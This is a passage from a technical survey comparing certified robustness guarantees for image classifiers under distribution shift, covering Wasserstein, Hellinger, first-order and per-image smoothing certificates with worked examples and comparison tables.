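Adding noise also satisfies the stronger condition that Sinha and colleagues need, which is that the loss be smooth. In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) prove that if a loss lies between 0 and M, its average over Gaussian noise is smooth with L = 2M/σ². With this averaging, Sinha and colleagues' certificate also applies to ReLU networks.

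The constant L is still large. It is 200 when σ = 0.1 and the loss is at most 1, so γ has to be at least 100 for the proof to exclude false peaks. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 then adds at least 0.25 to the bound on the loss. If the loss counts errors, the accuracy theorem limits the increase to 0.197 for the same change. A smaller γ may work for a particular network, but using it requires examining that network again.

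Yang and colleagues also define the set of shifts awkwardly, by measuring the distance from the clean images to the shifted images with noise added. The noise therefore counts toward the allowed distance, adding dσ² to the mean squared change for an image with d values. As a result, their certificate at radius ρ is the same as that of Sinha and colleagues, applied to the smoothed loss at radius ρ − dσ². For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, dσ² is 30.7. The attack sizes they list for CIFAR-10 are at most 1.53, or 2.3 when squared, so they apparently exclude the noise. Applying Sinha and colleagues' certificate directly to the smoothed loss avoids the problem.

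They also train networks to minimize the bound. Under an attack of size 0.92, their ResNet-18 kept 66.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for a leading method that also trains on noisy attacked images. These results come from one 20-step attack, so they don't show what Yang and colleagues could certify. On MNIST, they found that adding noise at prediction time gave almost no protection to a network trained without noise, which agrees with the earlier point that stable accuracy is of little use unless the base model handles noisy copies well.

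### Overlap in place of distance

The certificate in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) requires only a bounded loss, not noise or smoothness. It therefore covers accuracy directly, and the paper computes it for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network. The model keeps its full accuracy because the method adds no noise to its input.

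They measure shifts by the Hellinger distance H. For distributions P and Q on finitely many points,

H² = 1 − the sum over all points of √(P(point) · Q(point)).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no point in common. The proof treats the square roots of each distribution's probabilities as a vector of length 1, so two distributions are close if the angle between their vectors is small.

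Their bound on the error rate is easiest to read in terms of angles. Choose a so that sin²a is the error on the original distribution, and t so that cos t = 1 − H². The error on the shifted distribution is then at most

sin²(a + t),

as long as a + t is no more than 90 degrees. For a model with an error of 10%, a is 18.4 degrees.

| Hellinger distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
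| Largest possible error | 20.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% | 74.8% |

Suppose the red values are doubled in every photograph of a finite dataset. If no recolored photograph is identical to any of the originals, every product in the sum is 0 and H is 1. The bound then allows 100% errors, as it would even if the red values had risen by only 1%. The accuracy theorem, with Gaussian color noise of σ = 10, limits the loss of accuracy from doubling the red values to 3.3 points.

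Real distributions may overlap more than this example suggests, because daylight photographs already vary in color. Suppose their color casts follow a normal distribution, independently of everything else in the picture, and new lighting shifts every cast by one standard deviation. H is then 0.34, and a model with a 10% error rate before the shift is guaranteed an error rate of at most 53% after it. A developer would have trouble verifying this assumption. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from data remains largely an open problem. In the randomized model, the developer adds the color variation herself, so she knows its distribution.

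One experiment compared the Hellinger bound with the certificate of Sinha and colleagues on artificial data from a mixture of normal distributions, shifting every point by the same amount. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became useless as the shift grew, and it was weaker for wider and deeper networks, whereas the Hellinger bound depended only on the mean and variance of the loss. However, shifted normal distributions always overlap, so the experiment could not test shifts between distributions that don't overlap, for which the Hellinger bound fails.

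Weber and colleagues also tested a color shift that affects only some of the images. In Colored MNIST, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red during training, and the network learns to tell the two groups apart by color. When a fraction of the digits switch colors, it gets about that fraction wrong. For a model that was perfect before the switch, the bound on the error equals this fraction, apart from sampling error. But when all the digits switch, H is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

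Random hue rotation would handle both cases, because rotating the hue by 120 degrees turns green digits red in one direction and red digits green in the other. Color would no longer be informative, so the base model would have to learn the shapes of the digits.

### When the proportions of the classes change

The Hellinger bound applies to changes in how common each label is, which the accuracy theorem excludes. Suppose the share of cats in a set of cat and dog images rises from half to three quarters, while the cats and dogs themselves look the same as before. The Hellinger distance H is 0.18, and a model with a 10% error rate before the change has an error rate of at most 30.4% afterwards.

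That limit is far from tight for this shift. Even if all the errors fall on cats, the model mislabels 20% of cats, and the new error rate is 15%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative for a change in class proportions alone, because it also covers every other shift at the same Hellinger distance.

A developer who has measured accuracy separately for each class can reweight the results by the new class proportions. If accuracy is 95% for cats and 85% for dogs, and the new data is 75% cats and 25% dogs, the new accuracy is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 85 = 92.5%. She can also apply the accuracy theorem, which holds within each class. If lighting also shifts the colors by 1 on average in both classes, and σ is 10, accuracy is at least 88.5% after both changes. This removes one of the main gaps in the Wasserstein guarantee, provided she knows the new proportions. It gives no guarantee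 for a class that was absent from the test set, whereas the Hellinger bound remains valid if such a class appears.

### Estimates for small attacks

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, take a different approach to Wasserstein attackers. They calculate how fast the worst-case loss starts to rise as the attacker's budget δ grows from zero. If δ limits the root-mean-square change, the worst-case loss is

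the original loss + δ · (root-mean-square size of the gradients) + an error that shrinks faster than δ.

The best attack changes each image in proportion to the size of its gradient. Suppose two images have gradients of size 1 and 3, and δ is 0.1. The attacker changes them by 0.045 and 0.134, which raises the average loss by 0.224. Changing both by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.2.

The calculation assumes a Lipschitz loss, but its formula does not use the Lipschitz constant. ReLU networks can meet this assumption, unlike the smoothness condition of Sinha and colleagues. The calculation is also quick because it needs only the gradients at the original images.

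The weakness of the first-order analysis by Bai and colleagues is that the size of its error term is unknown at any particular budget. They derive a lower bound on accuracy from the same analysis, but this bound is also accurate only to first order. Unlike the accuracy theorem, it therefore doesn't rule out a larger loss of accuracy at a given δ.

They also mostly exclude the kind of budget that Kumar and colleagues use, a limit on the plain average change. Under that limit, the linear formula would put the entire budget into the images with the steepest gradients. A few images would move so far that the gradients at their starting points would be a poor guide to their new loss.

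Bai, He and colleagues (2025) later used such attacks for training, in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They started with five networks that already resisted per-image attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained them for up to 20 more epochs against attackers with a root-mean-square budget. This improved the networks' accuracy under those attacks and maintained their resistance to per-image ones, although networks pretrained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images gained less. Networks like these would be a more demanding baseline for Kumar and colleagues than the undefended models in their attack experiments. But the accuracies of these networks are also measured under attacks, not proven.

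### Averaging per-image certificates

Per-image certificates can also give a lower bound on accuracy over a whole distribution. Suppose the classifier provably labels a fraction A of the images correctly under every change smaller than r. If the average change is ε, at most a fraction ε/r of the images can change by r or more, so accuracy after the shift is at least A − ε/r.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels within radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. If an attacker changes images by 0.05 on average, at most 10% of them can change by 0.5 or more, so at least 39% keep a correct label. The same subtraction works for the brightness certificates of Li and colleagues, with the radius and average change measured in added brightness.

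If the developer knows the certified radius of every test image, she can get a stronger guarantee by adding up the radii, smallest first, until the total reaches the attacker's budget.

A hard limit on each image allows a stronger conclusion, even without a vote. The earlier formula for a single image, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), is convex in p, the probability of a correct label before a change of size r. By Jensen's inequality, the randomized model's accuracy after the shift is therefore at least

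Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − r/σ),

where A is now its average accuracy before the shift. The developer needs only the same test run as for the accuracy theorem.

The table compares these guarantees for Gaussian noise. In each row, every image has the same probability of being labeled correctly after noise is added, and the figures ignore sampling error.

| Probability of a correct label | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
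| One copy, average change 0.5σ (accuracy theorem) | 70.3% | 79.3% | 80.2% |
| Majority vote, average change 0.5σ | 61.0% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| One copy, no image changes by more than 0.5σ | 78.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Majority vote, no image changes by 0.5σ or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the shift is limited on each image, per-image reasoning gives a much stronger guarantee than the accuracy theorem. If only the average shift is limited, the vote over noisy copies has an advantage only when the model is right on nearly all of them. Some images usually lie close to a real model's decision boundary, and an attacker can make the vote wrong on those with a very small change.

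One could also apply the Hellinger bound to the noisy copies, since these always overlap, but this has no advantage at the values tried here. For a model with 1% error and a limit of 0.5σ on each image, the Hellinger bound on the error is 11.7%, while the per-image formula gives 3.4%. If the 0.5σ limit applies only to the average, the Hellinger bound is 30%, while the accuracy theorem gives 20.7%.

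Recent work on per-image certificates may nevertheless be useful for the accuracy theorem. A popular design passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before an ordinary classifier labels it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that the cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that makes this mismatch as harmful as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

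The "covariate shift" in their title arises inside the system, so their certificates do not cover a change in the camera's images. But a developer could put the same denoiser into the randomized model of Kumar and colleagues. Denoising, like clipping after the random transformation, leaves ψ unchanged, so the guarantee would improve by however much the denoiser raises the starting accuracy.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

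Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a per-image certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted label, so if an attacker has already altered the image, the certificate may certify the wrong label. In their example, a classifier that favors the same label with probability 0.75 on every image is useless, yet it would receive a certificate of radius 0.67σ for each one.

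They add that an attacker can use a certificate to learn how far to search for a successful change, and that users may neglect other precautions because they trust the word "guarantee". In their view, the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can currently act on.

The useless classifier is less of a problem for results on labeled test sets, where researchers usually count an image only if its certified label is also correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that the true label is available in such experiments, but their objection concerns systems in use, where nobody knows the correct label of a new image.

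The accuracy theorem avoids part of this criticism. It starts from measured accuracy, so a classifier that always gives the same label would start at 10% on CIFAR-10, whatever noise is used. Its certificate is also a single curve for the whole distribution, so an attacker can learn little from it about where any particular image is vulnerable. But the certificate can't be used to identify altered images either.

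They also object that an attacker can choose a type of change that the certificate does not measure, and this applies to both kinds of guarantee. Even among pixel changes, a certificate for one norm may cover little under another. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only very faint changes to a whole CIFAR-10 image. A color certificate does not cover an attack that changes only one pixel.

Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. One is that partial protection is still an improvement. They agree, but think that presenting it as a guarantee will probably make people complacent. The other is that certificates are still research tools for technical users, who can be expected to understand the limits. They answer that the results will reach people who don't understand those limits. Neither answer shows that a certificate makes a system less secure when its users know which changes it covers.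 For users of the accuracy theorem to know this, the certified accuracy has to be stated with the transformation, the average budget and when the model draws its noise.

### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Assumptions | Shifts covered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Random noise or a composable random transformation at prediction time | Average change up to ε, labels fixed | Lower bound on accuracy |
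| Sinha and colleagues | Smooth loss and a large enough γ | Mean squared change up to ρ, labels fixed | Upper bound on average loss |
| Yang and colleagues | Bounded loss, Gaussian noise | Mean squared change up to ρ, including the noise | Upper bound on the average loss with noise |
| Weber and colleagues | Bounded loss, any model | Any shift within a Hellinger distance, including new class proportions | Bounds on average loss or error |
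| Bai and colleagues | Lipschitz loss, small budget | Wasserstein attacks, mostly excluding limits on the plain average | First-order estimates of loss and accuracy |
| Cohen and colleagues | Gaussian noise and a majority vote | Any change to one image within its radius | A stable label for that image |
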